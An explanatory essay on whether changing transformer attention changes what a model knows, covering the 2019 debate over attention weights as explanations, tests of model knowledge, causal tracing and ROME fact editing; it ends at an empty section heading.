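# Can changing where a transformer attends change what it knows?

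## How attention works, and what it means for a model to know a fact

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all of today's large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It alternates between attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. A model's factual knowledge, such as which city a building is in, seems to be stored largely in the MLP layers. Many researchers nevertheless intervene on attention. They have swapped its weights, blocked it between chosen words, strengthened or weakened parts of it, directed it to passages of a prompt, and spread it more evenly to make a model forget.

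Changing where a transformer attends often alters its answers, but it is harder to say whether this also alters what the model knows. A model that stops answering "Seattle" may have lost the fact, or it may still hold the fact but fail to produce it. Telling these apart requires understanding how attention works and having a usable definition of knowing.

### From prompt to answer

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a competent model continues with "Seattle". That word isn't in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same across prompts. A fact held in the weights is stored knowledge, as distinct from a fact that the prompt supplies.

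The model begins by giving each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This is the first version of that position's hidden state, and every layer adds something to it. In a simplified form of the notation that Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, use, one layer does this at each position:

x′ = x + a + m, where m = MLP(x + a)

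Here x is the hidden state before the layer, x′ is the hidden state after it, a is what attention adds, and m is what the MLP layer adds. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the hidden state to a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at "of" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

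An MLP layer working at "of" has no access to the words "Space Needle" except through attention, the only component that carries anything between positions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, define it as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

At each position, the model multiplies the hidden state by three trained matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. The dot product of the query at "of" with the key at "Needle" gives a score for that pair. The model divides each score by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, to keep the scores from growing too large for training to work well. The softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and these weights are the attention pattern. The output at "of" is the sum of all the values, each multiplied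 by its weight. In models that write from left to right, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of zero.

A layer runs many such units, called heads, in parallel; the original model had eight per layer. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and an output matrix that maps its mixed vector back into the space of the hidden state. The layer adds up the heads' outputs. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head does two separable jobs. Its query and key matrices determine which positions it draws on, and its value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and how it writes this at the destination.

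### The MLP layer as a memory

Feed-forward layers, another name for MLP layers, hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Leaving out some constants, such a layer computes

FF(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Each row of K is a key, a pattern that the incoming vector x may match. The product xKᵀ gives one number per key. The function f turns these numbers into coefficients, in the simplest case by replacing negative numbers with zero. The layer's output is the sum of the rows of V, each multiplied by the corresponding key's coefficient.

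"Keys" and "values" mean different things in the two formulas. An attention head computes its keys and values from the prompt. An MLP layer's keys and values are trained weights, the same for every prompt, which is how the layer can supply a word that the prompt lacks. Its coefficients, unlike attention weights, don't have to sum to one.

To test the reading, Geva and colleagues took a 16-layer language model with 4,096 keys in each layer and sampled 160 keys. For each key, they retrieved the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students what the passages had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. The evidence on values is thinner. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word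 that came after its key's most activating passage up to 3.5% of the time, far above the chance rate of 0.0004%. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

A fact about the Space Needle comes from a combination of memories rather than a single one. A typical input activated hundreds of memories in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. Current models use a gated version of the layer, in which a further matrix helps to set each coefficient, but the output is still a sum of weighted values. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this key-value interpretation to models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They found the layers' own features about as easy to interpret as those extracted by sparse autoencoders,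 which are separate networks trained for that purpose.

Applied to the running prompt, the account of Geva, Bastings and colleagues is roughly that early MLP layers at "Needle" add many of the tower's attributes to the hidden state there (fact lookup), and later attention heads carry the requested attribute to "of" (attribute extraction). Causal tracing, which damages the input and restores one internal state at a time, also suggests that lookup happens in MLP layers.

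### Three changes that share a name

Researchers describe three quite different operations as changes to attention.

A *pattern change* replaces the attention weights a head uses to mix its values, but leaves the trained matrices as they are. One example is blocking, which sets a position's score to minus infinity so that the head gives it no weight. Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment that cleanly separates the pattern from the rest of the model's computation. They run the model once and record every pattern, then run it again with those patterns frozen.

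An *output change* scales or replaces what the head adds to the hidden state without changing the attention pattern. Multiplying by zero removes the head's contribution, and multiplying by two doubles it.

*Head training* changes the query, key, value or output matrices, and the change applies to every later prompt. New query and key matrices produce new attention patterns, while new value and output matrices can also hold facts. Geva and colleagues found heads whose value and output matrices map a subject fairly directly to one of its attributes. Because this can happen, *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), which places MLP layers built to hold facts inside small transformers, includes a special accuracy measure to check that the transformer has not memorised the facts in its attention weights instead. The claim that attention does not store facts is therefore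 too strong as a general rule, but there is a short proof of the narrower claim that a new pattern stores nothing.

### What a new pattern can do

Consider one early head at the position of "Needle". Suppose that it draws only on "Space" and on "Needle" itself, and that its values have just two numbers each: (4, 0) at "Space" and (0, 2) at "Needle". With a pattern of 0.9 and 0.1 the head produces

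0.9 × (4, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 2) = (3.6, 0.2)

A researcher now flattens the pattern to 0.5 and 0.5:

0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (2, 1)

The output has moved a good deal, but only along the straight line between the two values. No attention pattern can produce (4, 2), (5, 0) or (0, 0). With three values, the possible outputs fill a triangle, and in general they fill the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the values. *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (2020) derives this limit from the fact that the weights are positive and sum to one. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) adds the converse, that a head can reach every point of the hull if its scores are unrestricted.

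*Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) points out that averaging can shrink the spread of the values but never enlarge it, and that a head cannot easily output nothing. Silencing or amplifying a head in an experiment therefore generally requires changing its output, which is not subject to the limit on attention patterns. Changing the pattern can only reselect among the values already available to the head. If none of them carries any trace of Seattle, and the output matrix does not supply one, no change to the pattern will make the head write Seattle.

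That holds for one head in one layer, and a transformer has dozens of layers. The head's output becomes part of the input to the MLP layer above it, as in m = MLP(x + a). To keep the numbers small, suppose the MLP layer receives the head's output unchanged and contains two memories. One has the key (1, −3) and a value that favours "Seattle". The other has the key (−1, 3) and a value that favours "London", where an obelisk called Cleopatra's Needle stands.

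With the original pattern, the Seattle key gives 3.6 − 0.6 = 3 and the London key gives −3, which f turns into zero, so the layer writes Seattle. With the flattened pattern, the Seattle key gives 2 − 3 = −1, which f also turns into zero, and the London key gives 1, so the layer writes London. Both memories are unchanged and the head still only averages its two values, but the layer retrieves a different fact. This is the gap in the weighted-average argument, because changing an early pattern can change which fact the later MLP layers retrieve, and through them which values are available to the later heads. In some models, such as GPT-J, attention and MLP run in parallel within a layer, so the effect begins one layer later.

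This happens only if the change is large enough. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the Seattle key in the example still gives 1 and the London key nothing; the switch happens only when the weight on "Space" falls below 0.6. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this tolerance in one-layer transformers. It defines a margin as how much better the MLP layer's output matches the right answer than a wrong one. An MLP layer stores its facts as soon as every margin is positive. In the paper's experiments, though, a transformer could not reliably use those facts until the margins were clearly above zero, because attention always delivers a noisy version of the key, and the noise grows with the number of distracting tokens. A slight disturbance of attention can therefore make a fact with a small margin inaccessible even though the MLP layer still stores it.

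### Four tests of knowing

No agreed definition of knowledge settles whether the altered model, which now answers "London", still knows where the Space Needle is. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compared five accounts from philosophy and surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not in practice know things and 11% said that they do, compared with 31% and 34% of the computer scientists. Experiments on attention can test whether the information is in the model and whether the model can use it, without relying on a full philosophical account of knowledge.

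Most studies count a fact as known if the model fills in the blank correctly. This test is easy to run, but it can credit a model with knowledge it lacks or miss knowledge it has. Fierro and colleagues note that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but answer Hamburg when the sentence is worded differently.

**The model gives the answer under other wordings.** *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested models on 328 paraphrases covering 38 relations and found the models of that time poorly consistent. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes storing a fact from having dependable access to it. A model *encodes* a fact, meaning it has stored it, if it can reproduce the fact in at least one context resembling its training text, such as the opening of the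 Wikipedia article the fact comes from. It *knows* the fact, meaning it can access it dependably, if it correctly answers every question in a varied set, including reversed ones that give the city and ask for the tower.

**A model's knowledge of a fact can be read from its hidden states.** *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each right answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and scores the model's knowledge as the fraction of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. If the right answer is Seattle and it outranks 19 of 20 other cities, the score is 0.95. The ranking can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a simple classifier trained on its hidden states. The probe must not be trained on the tested fact, or the score would partly measure what the probe had learned.

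**The fact comes back after slight retraining.** This test suits models that have undergone unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) splits the facts meant to be removed into two groups, retrains the model on one and tests it on the other. The facts must be independent, so that learning where the Eiffel Tower stands doesn't help the model guess where the Space Needle does. If the retrained model still places the Space Needle in Seattle, the weights must still have held that fact. The test uses a strict idea of removal, in which the weights after unlearning should show no predictable difference if the fact had been different.

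Altering an attention pattern or rescaling a head only while the model runs leaves every weight unchanged. Once the alteration is removed, the model computes exactly what it did before on the same prompt. No retraining is therefore needed to establish that the alteration did not erase or rewrite a stored fact, however much it changed the answers. But this reversibility does not show where the fact is stored. If a researcher switched off an MLP layer that does hold the Space Needle's city, the answer would also disappear, then return when the layer was switched back on.

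So there are two hypotheses to compare when a change to attention makes "Seattle" disappear. Localisation is the claim that the changed component held the fact. Rerouting means that the fact stayed where it was and the change affected only whether or how it reached the answer. For a change made by training, they predict:

| Test | Localisation: the changed part held the fact and lost it | Rerouting: only access changed |
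|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer to the original prompt | No | No |
| Gives it under other wordings | No, under any wording | Perhaps, if another wording relies on a route that the change spared |
| Holds it in readable form in the hidden states | No | Yes if the change acts after fact lookup; perhaps not if it acts before |
| Recovers it after retraining on other facts | No | Yes |

Rerunning the original prompt is the test researchers use most often, but it cannot separate the hypotheses. A successful probe is good evidence for rerouting, but a failed one proves little. The early pattern change in the example above would keep Seattle out of the hidden states, so a probe would not find it even though the memory is intact. Deeb and Roger make the same point about unlearned models, noting that probes read activations and can miss what the weights still contain. Retraining tests the weights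 most directly, but failure to recover a fact this way is not conclusive either, since some methods are designed to make retraining harder. A model may also store a fact in more than one place, so it could lose one copy for good and still pass the later tests using another.

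## The 2019 dispute: swapping attention weights without changing the answer

Before researchers asked whether changing attention alters what a model knows, they were reading attention weights to explain a model's answers. They usually display the weights as a heatmap, which shades each input word by its weight, and take the darkest words to be the ones that mattered. The practice began with translation systems, whose weights often linked a word to its translation, and spread to tasks such as assigning medical codes to clinical notes. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) noticed a problem with it in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*. Their model judged how one sentence was related to another, and its heatmaps for three sentence pairs looked very similar even though its decisions were completely different and all correct.

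In 2019 three papers tested the practice by changing the weights and watching the output. Most of the models were not transformers. A typical one used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and carries a summary along as it goes. This produces a hidden state hₜ at each word t. A single attention layer averages the hidden states with weights αₜ, and a last layer turns the average into a prediction:

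ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ is a trained vector, and σ squeezes the resulting score into a probability between 0 and 1.

### The same prediction from different words

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They trained models to classify film reviews, news stories, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge pairs of sentences.

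They compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when the word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was a modest 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey or baseball. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

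For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled the weights among the words 100 times for each text. In many texts the output barely moved, even where one word had held a large weight. They then searched for the most different weights α̃ that would leave the prediction nearly unchanged:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) while ŷ changes by at most 0.01

They allowed 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It ranges from 0, when the weights are identical, to about 0.69, when the two sets give weight to none of the same words. For many texts, the search found weights with a JSD close to that maximum.

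For one negative film review, the trained model put much of its attention weight on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for a negative verdict. The search moved the weight to "was", and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. A heatmap highlighting "waste" therefore doesn't establish why the model classified the review as negative, since one highlighting "was" fits the output equally well.

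The discharge summaries of diabetic patients were an exception. A few words in them seem to have determined the prediction, and moving attention weight off those words changed it. Jain and Wallace also conceded that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce the weights their search had found.

### How many weights have to go

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim: that a weight shows how much the hidden state it multiplies matters to the decision, regardless of how that hidden state relates to the original word. They set chosen weights to zero and scaled up the rest to sum to one again. For example, zeroing the first of the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Their models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible labels.

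In one group of models, the final attention layer assigned weights to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the label.

Serrano and Smith then removed weights one at a time until the label changed. If attention ranked the hidden states by importance, removing the highest weights first should have changed the label soonest. They compared this order with one based on gradients. In every model whose hidden states drew on surrounding text, the number of documents where the gradient order changed the label sooner was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did. In models that applied a single attention layer to all the words of a document, often hundreds, the label often stayed the same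 even after a large share of the weights had been removed. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention weights do predict importance, but noisily, which is a milder conclusion than Jain and Wallace's.

### The reply: weights belong to a trained model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the swaps. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and picked new ones separately for each text. Nobody had shown a single model that would produce such weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on the two-way classification tasks.

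The first question was whether the models needed attention at all. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained them with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, which measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news stories. They remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets.

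Next they trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were surprisingly stable on single sentences from film reviews, but varied so much on the records of patients without diabetes that Jain and Wallace's extreme alternatives look less remarkable.

In the third test, they froze the LSTM model's trained attention weights and used them in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights evidently carried information about the words that a quite different model could use.

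Finally, they trained a complete rival model to copy the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. The rival minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the rival and b the original. TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL is another measure of the distance between their weights, and λ sets how much distance in the weights is worth. On IMDB one rival reached an average JSD of 0.405 while its predictions shifted by only 0.014 and its F1 score stayed at 0.906. So rivals do exist, though on most datasets moving the weights cost more in changed predictions than the text-by-text search had suggested. The rivals' weights were also poor guides for the simpler network, which scored 0.503 with them on the diabetes records and 0.700 on IMDB, against 0.753 and 0.905 with the original weights. On records of anaemia patients, however, the rival's weights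 worked just as well.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned what the swaps could prove in principle. Finding a second set of weights shows that the first is not the only explanation, but it may still be one. This objection is stronger if an explanation only has to be plausible, meaning that it makes sense to a reader, because several heatmaps can be plausible at once. If an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model actually reached its output, they thought it reasonable to demand a unique one. They also treated the alternative weights they had found themselves as a reason for caution, so the two papers are closer than their titles suggest.

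### Why the swaps could work

Part of the reason is arithmetic. The prediction formula is equivalent to

ŷ = σ(Σₜ αₜsₜ), where sₜ = θ · hₜ

Each hidden state has a score sₜ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores. The average IMDB review has 179 words, each with its own attention weight. The weights must sum to one, and their weighted average of the scores must stay the same to preserve the prediction. These two constraints leave 177 dimensions in which the weights can change without affecting the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave this freedom as one reason why it was unsurprising that alternative weights could be found.

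The recurrent network also allows large shifts in attention that barely change the prediction. As an invented example, suppose "waste" has a score of −9.2, every other word has a score of 0, and the model puts half its weight on "waste". The average score is −4.6, and the prediction is σ(−4.6) = 0.01. Moving all the weight to "was" changes the prediction to σ(0) = 0.5. But if the network has already spread the evidence through the text, so that every hidden state scores about −4.6, the prediction is about 0.01 under any weights. The model can then attend only to "was" because the hidden state for "was" contains evidence from "waste".

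Serrano and Smith's comparison of architectures supports this account. Labels changed after fewer removals in models whose hidden states drew only on neighbouring words, and after fewer still in models with no mixing between words. In the models with no mixing, ranking by attention weight did about as well as ranking by gradient, or better.

The effect of swapping attention weights also depends on the task. In a classifier that reads a single text, a fixed trained vector serves as the query, so each word's score depends only on its own hidden state. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argued in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) that attention in such a classifier is only a gate that turns each word up or down. When the input contains a question and a passage, the question determines which parts of the passage are relevant, and attention has to select them. To measure the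 difference, they gave models equal attention weights either throughout training or only after training.

| Task | Normal score | Equal weights throughout | Equal weights after training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| Questions on news articles (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

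The translation scores are in BLEU points, which measure overlap with reference translations, and the others are percentages of correct answers. In these results, swapping attention weights did the least damage on the tasks that relied least on attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that even in Jain and Wallace's results, shuffling the weights considerably changed the answers to the CNN questions.

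### From one attention layer to many

In the 2019 classifiers, the LSTM mixed information between words before attention averaged the results, whereas in a transformer attention does the mixing itself. Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled the weights in BERT, an early transformer, and in a translation transformer. Performance fell substantially on all three kinds of task, including single-text classification. So although the weights were easy to swap in those classifiers, this does not hold for transformers in general.

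Having many layers also makes the result of a swap harder to interpret. Grimsley and colleagues objected in 2020 that a causal explanation requires changing one thing while holding the rest constant, and that this is impossible for attention in a deep network. Jain and Wallace could at least hold the hidden states constant, because their models computed the hidden states before applying attention. In a transformer, changing the attention weights in an early layer also changes the hidden states in later layers.

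The warning against reading weights as importance does carry over. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what a word contributes in a classifier with one layer and several heads. For each head, the leading term is proportional to

αₜ W vₜ

where vₜ is the word's value and W holds the weights of the final layer. If Wvₜ is zero, this contribution vanishes however large the attention weight αₜ is. If it is negative, the word counts against the prediction, which a heatmap of positive weights cannot show. The heads also tend to concentrate on different words, so averaging their weights can give a different ranking from taking the highest weight in any head. The formulas cover only one layer, but more layers add further steps between a weight and the answer. For transformers, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the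 length of the whole weighted vector, since a large weight on a short vector adds little.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the dispute to models that generate text. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of four small language models. At a distance of five tokens, the largest bonus raised the weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve overall. GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models showed no significant gain, while OPT-1.3B gained up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and lost up to 1.5 at longer ones. The larger LLaMA model did worse, though this result comes from only two runs.

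Inserting new commas at clause boundaries, by contrast, reduced the loss of predictive accuracy in several of the models. Dangal and Shakya infer that such tokens matter more for what their hidden states contain than for how much attention they receive. This is plausible, but they did not check whether the bonus had shifted attention at the longer distances, where they report no benefit. Applying the same bonus to all heads also reveals little about any one of them.

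### What to use instead of a heatmap

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions when saliency methods exist. These methods estimate how much each input word affects the output through the whole network, for example by multiplying a word's vector by its gradient, or by blanking the word out and running the model again. Attention weights describe only one step in the network, where each hidden state may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova saw no reason for a developer who wants to know which words drove a prediction to prefer attention, though they thought its role inside the model was well worth studying.

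Saliency methods also have problems. Blanking out a word creates a text unlike anything in training, which alone may change the output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a test on image classifiers in which most of the methods produced similar pictures whether or not the network had been properly trained. It also cites Neely and colleagues' objection that agreement between two methods is no evidence for either unless one is already close to ideal. This weakens the comparison with gradients, the part of *Attention is not Explanation* that Wiegreffe and Pinter had found convincing.

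One way to address the dispute is to check attention weights against interventions. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits a weighted combination of many heads' attention to predict how the output changes when parts of the source text are removed. This method performs about as well as others that need far more computation. So attention weights do contain usable information about causes, but extracting it requires first measuring some effects to learn which heads to rely on. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the field moved in a similar way, from displaying attention patterns to intervening on heads.

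Some researchers still use attention weights as explanations. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, built a model that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case and presents the sentences with the highest weights as those "most responsible". The model avoids one weakness of the 2019 models because it encodes each sentence separately before attention combines them. In this respect it resembles the unmixed models in which Serrano and Smith found attention weights most informative.

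### Causes, effects and stored facts

The 2019 dispute was mainly about whether a model answered as it did because of the words with high attention weights. Whether changing the weights changes the answer is a separate question. In the film reviews, a high weight on "waste" might correctly show where the model drew its evidence, but moving that weight could still leave the answer unchanged because the same evidence was available at "was". In the Space Needle example, flattening the attention pattern did change the answer, but a heatmap of that head would not show that an MLP layer had supplied the city.

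Neither matter shows where a fact is stored. The 2019 experiments weren't designed to test that, because the evidence for each prediction was in the review, record or passage the model had just read. If a model still answers "Seattle" after a swap, the head may still play a role, since the model may have another route to the fact. A changed answer would also be inconclusive, because the fact may be stored in the head or the swap may only have rerouted information.

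Dangal and Shakya link their results to earlier evidence that MLP layers store facts. But the facts in their retrieval test were about invented names and appeared in the prompt, so the test doesn't show where a model stores facts. Attention knockout, which blocks chosen connections at chosen layers, is better for tracing a stored fact's route through the model. Finding where the model retrieves the fact also requires intervening on the hidden states and MLP layers.

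## Causal tracing: restoring single states to find where facts are looked up

Causal tracing is a way to find where a model retrieves a fact. Researchers damage the subject of the prompt until the model loses the answer, then restore its internal states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for language models' factual recall. The researchers applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters), then tested their conclusion by rewriting facts in the layers they had identified.

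### Three runs of one prompt

In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise is about three times as large as the normal variation between token vectors. It leaves the words "is in downtown" intact but hides most of the information about which building the prompt names, so the model usually gives a wrong answer.

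The restored run starts with the same noise, but the researchers overwrite one hidden state, at one position and one layer, with its value from the clean run. The model then computes everything after that point as usual. For the right answer o and a hidden state h, they define

total effect = P(o in the clean run) − P(o in the corrupted run)

indirect effect of h = P(o with h restored) − P(o in the corrupted run)

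Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.40 once a state at "Needle" is restored. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect of that state is 0.30. The indirect effects of different states don't add up to the total effect, because restoring a state in layer 10 also changes states in later layers.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise samples per prompt. The probability of the right answer averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

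### An early site and a late site

Restoring states in the last layers at the last token of the prompt brought the answer back, as expected, since the model computes its prediction from that position. More surprisingly, a second group of influential states appeared in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The average indirect effect there peaked at 8.7 points in layer 15, almost half the total effect. Meng and colleagues call the first group the late site and the second the early site.

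They then restored the MLP and attention contributions to the hidden state separately. Restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the early site, the MLP contributions raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, and the attention contributions by only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its contributions in ten layers around layer 32 raised the probability from 8.5% to 16.5%. The need to restore ten layers suggests that the model builds up the decisive information gradually, so these results point to a region rather than one layer.

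The pattern held when the researchers changed the shape of the noise or also corrupted the token after the subject, although weak noise did too little damage to measure. It did not hold for every fact, however. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than "Player". When the model completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, it seemed to rely mainly on "Madame". Causal tracing finds what drives an answer, which can be a guess based on a title as well as a recalled fact about the person.

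A large indirect effect also doesn't show that the weights there hold the fact. The noise destroys the subject's identity, so restoring any state that carries that identity can help the model recover the answer. A clean state at "Needle" might already contain "Seattle", or it might contain only enough of the name for later layers to look the city up.

### Severing the MLP layers

Meng and colleagues separated these possibilities by restoring a hidden state at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted-run values. The restored state could still influence the answer, but not through those MLP layers.

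States in the lowest layers lost their effect, evidently because they had helped only after later MLP layers processed them. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, so most of the necessary MLP processing had already happened by then. We would expect this if the middle MLP layers receive the identity of the subject and add facts about it.

Severing attention instead produced no such change, but this test misses some of what attention may contribute. When the researchers restore a state at "Needle", the states at "Space" remain noisy, so a head at "Needle" that draws on "Space" delivers noisy information whether or not they sever it. Severing it removes only what the head gains from the restored state at "Needle" itself. The experiment shows that MLP layers are needed on the route from the restored state to the answer, but it cannot rule out that early attention is needed too.

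These results led Meng and colleagues to propose that the middle MLP layers add memorised properties of the subject to its last token, and that attention in the upper layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. *Relation Before Entity*, a 2026 study, finds that at the prompt's last token, information about the requested relation starts to influence the answer in middle layers, while information about the subject does so only in late layers. The order was the same in four model architectures, which is consistent with the model identifying the requested relation before it retrieves the answer.

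### Writing a new fact into one MLP layer

If a middle MLP layer works as a memory, we should be able to replace one of its entries. Meng and colleagues tried this with rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one layer.

ROME treats an MLP layer's whole vector of coefficients, k, as a single key, and the layer's output, Wk, as the stored value, where W is the layer's second matrix. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it proceeds as follows:

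1. It records k at the last token of "Space Needle" in several short texts and takes the average, k\*.
2. It searches for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v\* replaces the layer's normal output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. It changes W so that k\* now produces v\*.

The formula for the last step is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

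The matrix C, estimated from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text, describes which keys the layer usually receives. Of all the changes that make k\* produce v\*, this one alters the layer's outputs for those keys the least.

The formula also shows why the edit still affects some other subjects. Suppose C is the identity matrix and k\* = (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old output exactly, but one with the key (0.8, 0.6) has its output shifted by 0.8 times the change made for the Space Needle. The model's output for a similar building may therefore move towards Paris as well.

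Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements that they built for the purpose. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, and they checked the same thing for paraphrases. For similar subjects, which should not change, they counted how often the original answer stayed more probable. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL over 7,500 separate edits:

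| Method | Edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training of one MLP layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary training spread the new answer to other subjects, and limiting the weight changes made the edit fail on many paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems, and did about as well on the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. Edits generalised best in the middle layers at the last subject token, which agrees with the tracing results. However, later work found that tracing poorly predicts the best layer for an individual edit.

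They also tried editing attention by training the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33, near the centre of the late site, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model answered "Rome" to the original prompt, but when asked what the Eiffel Tower was, it still described it as a symbol of France. After the ROME edit, it called the tower "the symbol of Rome". Judging by other wordings, the attention edit had changed a response without changing the fact behind it. But they trained only one late layer, so we can't infer from this what training early attention would do.

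ROME's edits don't cleanly replace a single memory entry. They work in one direction, so a model that now places the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for landmarks in Seattle. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings, and found that its hidden states reproduced the rings. A ROME edit to one fact distorted the states of many other entities, and distorted them more when it moved an entity further around its ring. They saw similar distortions in pretrained Llama and Mamba models after editing facts about the days of the week.

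### Seventeen models and three tests

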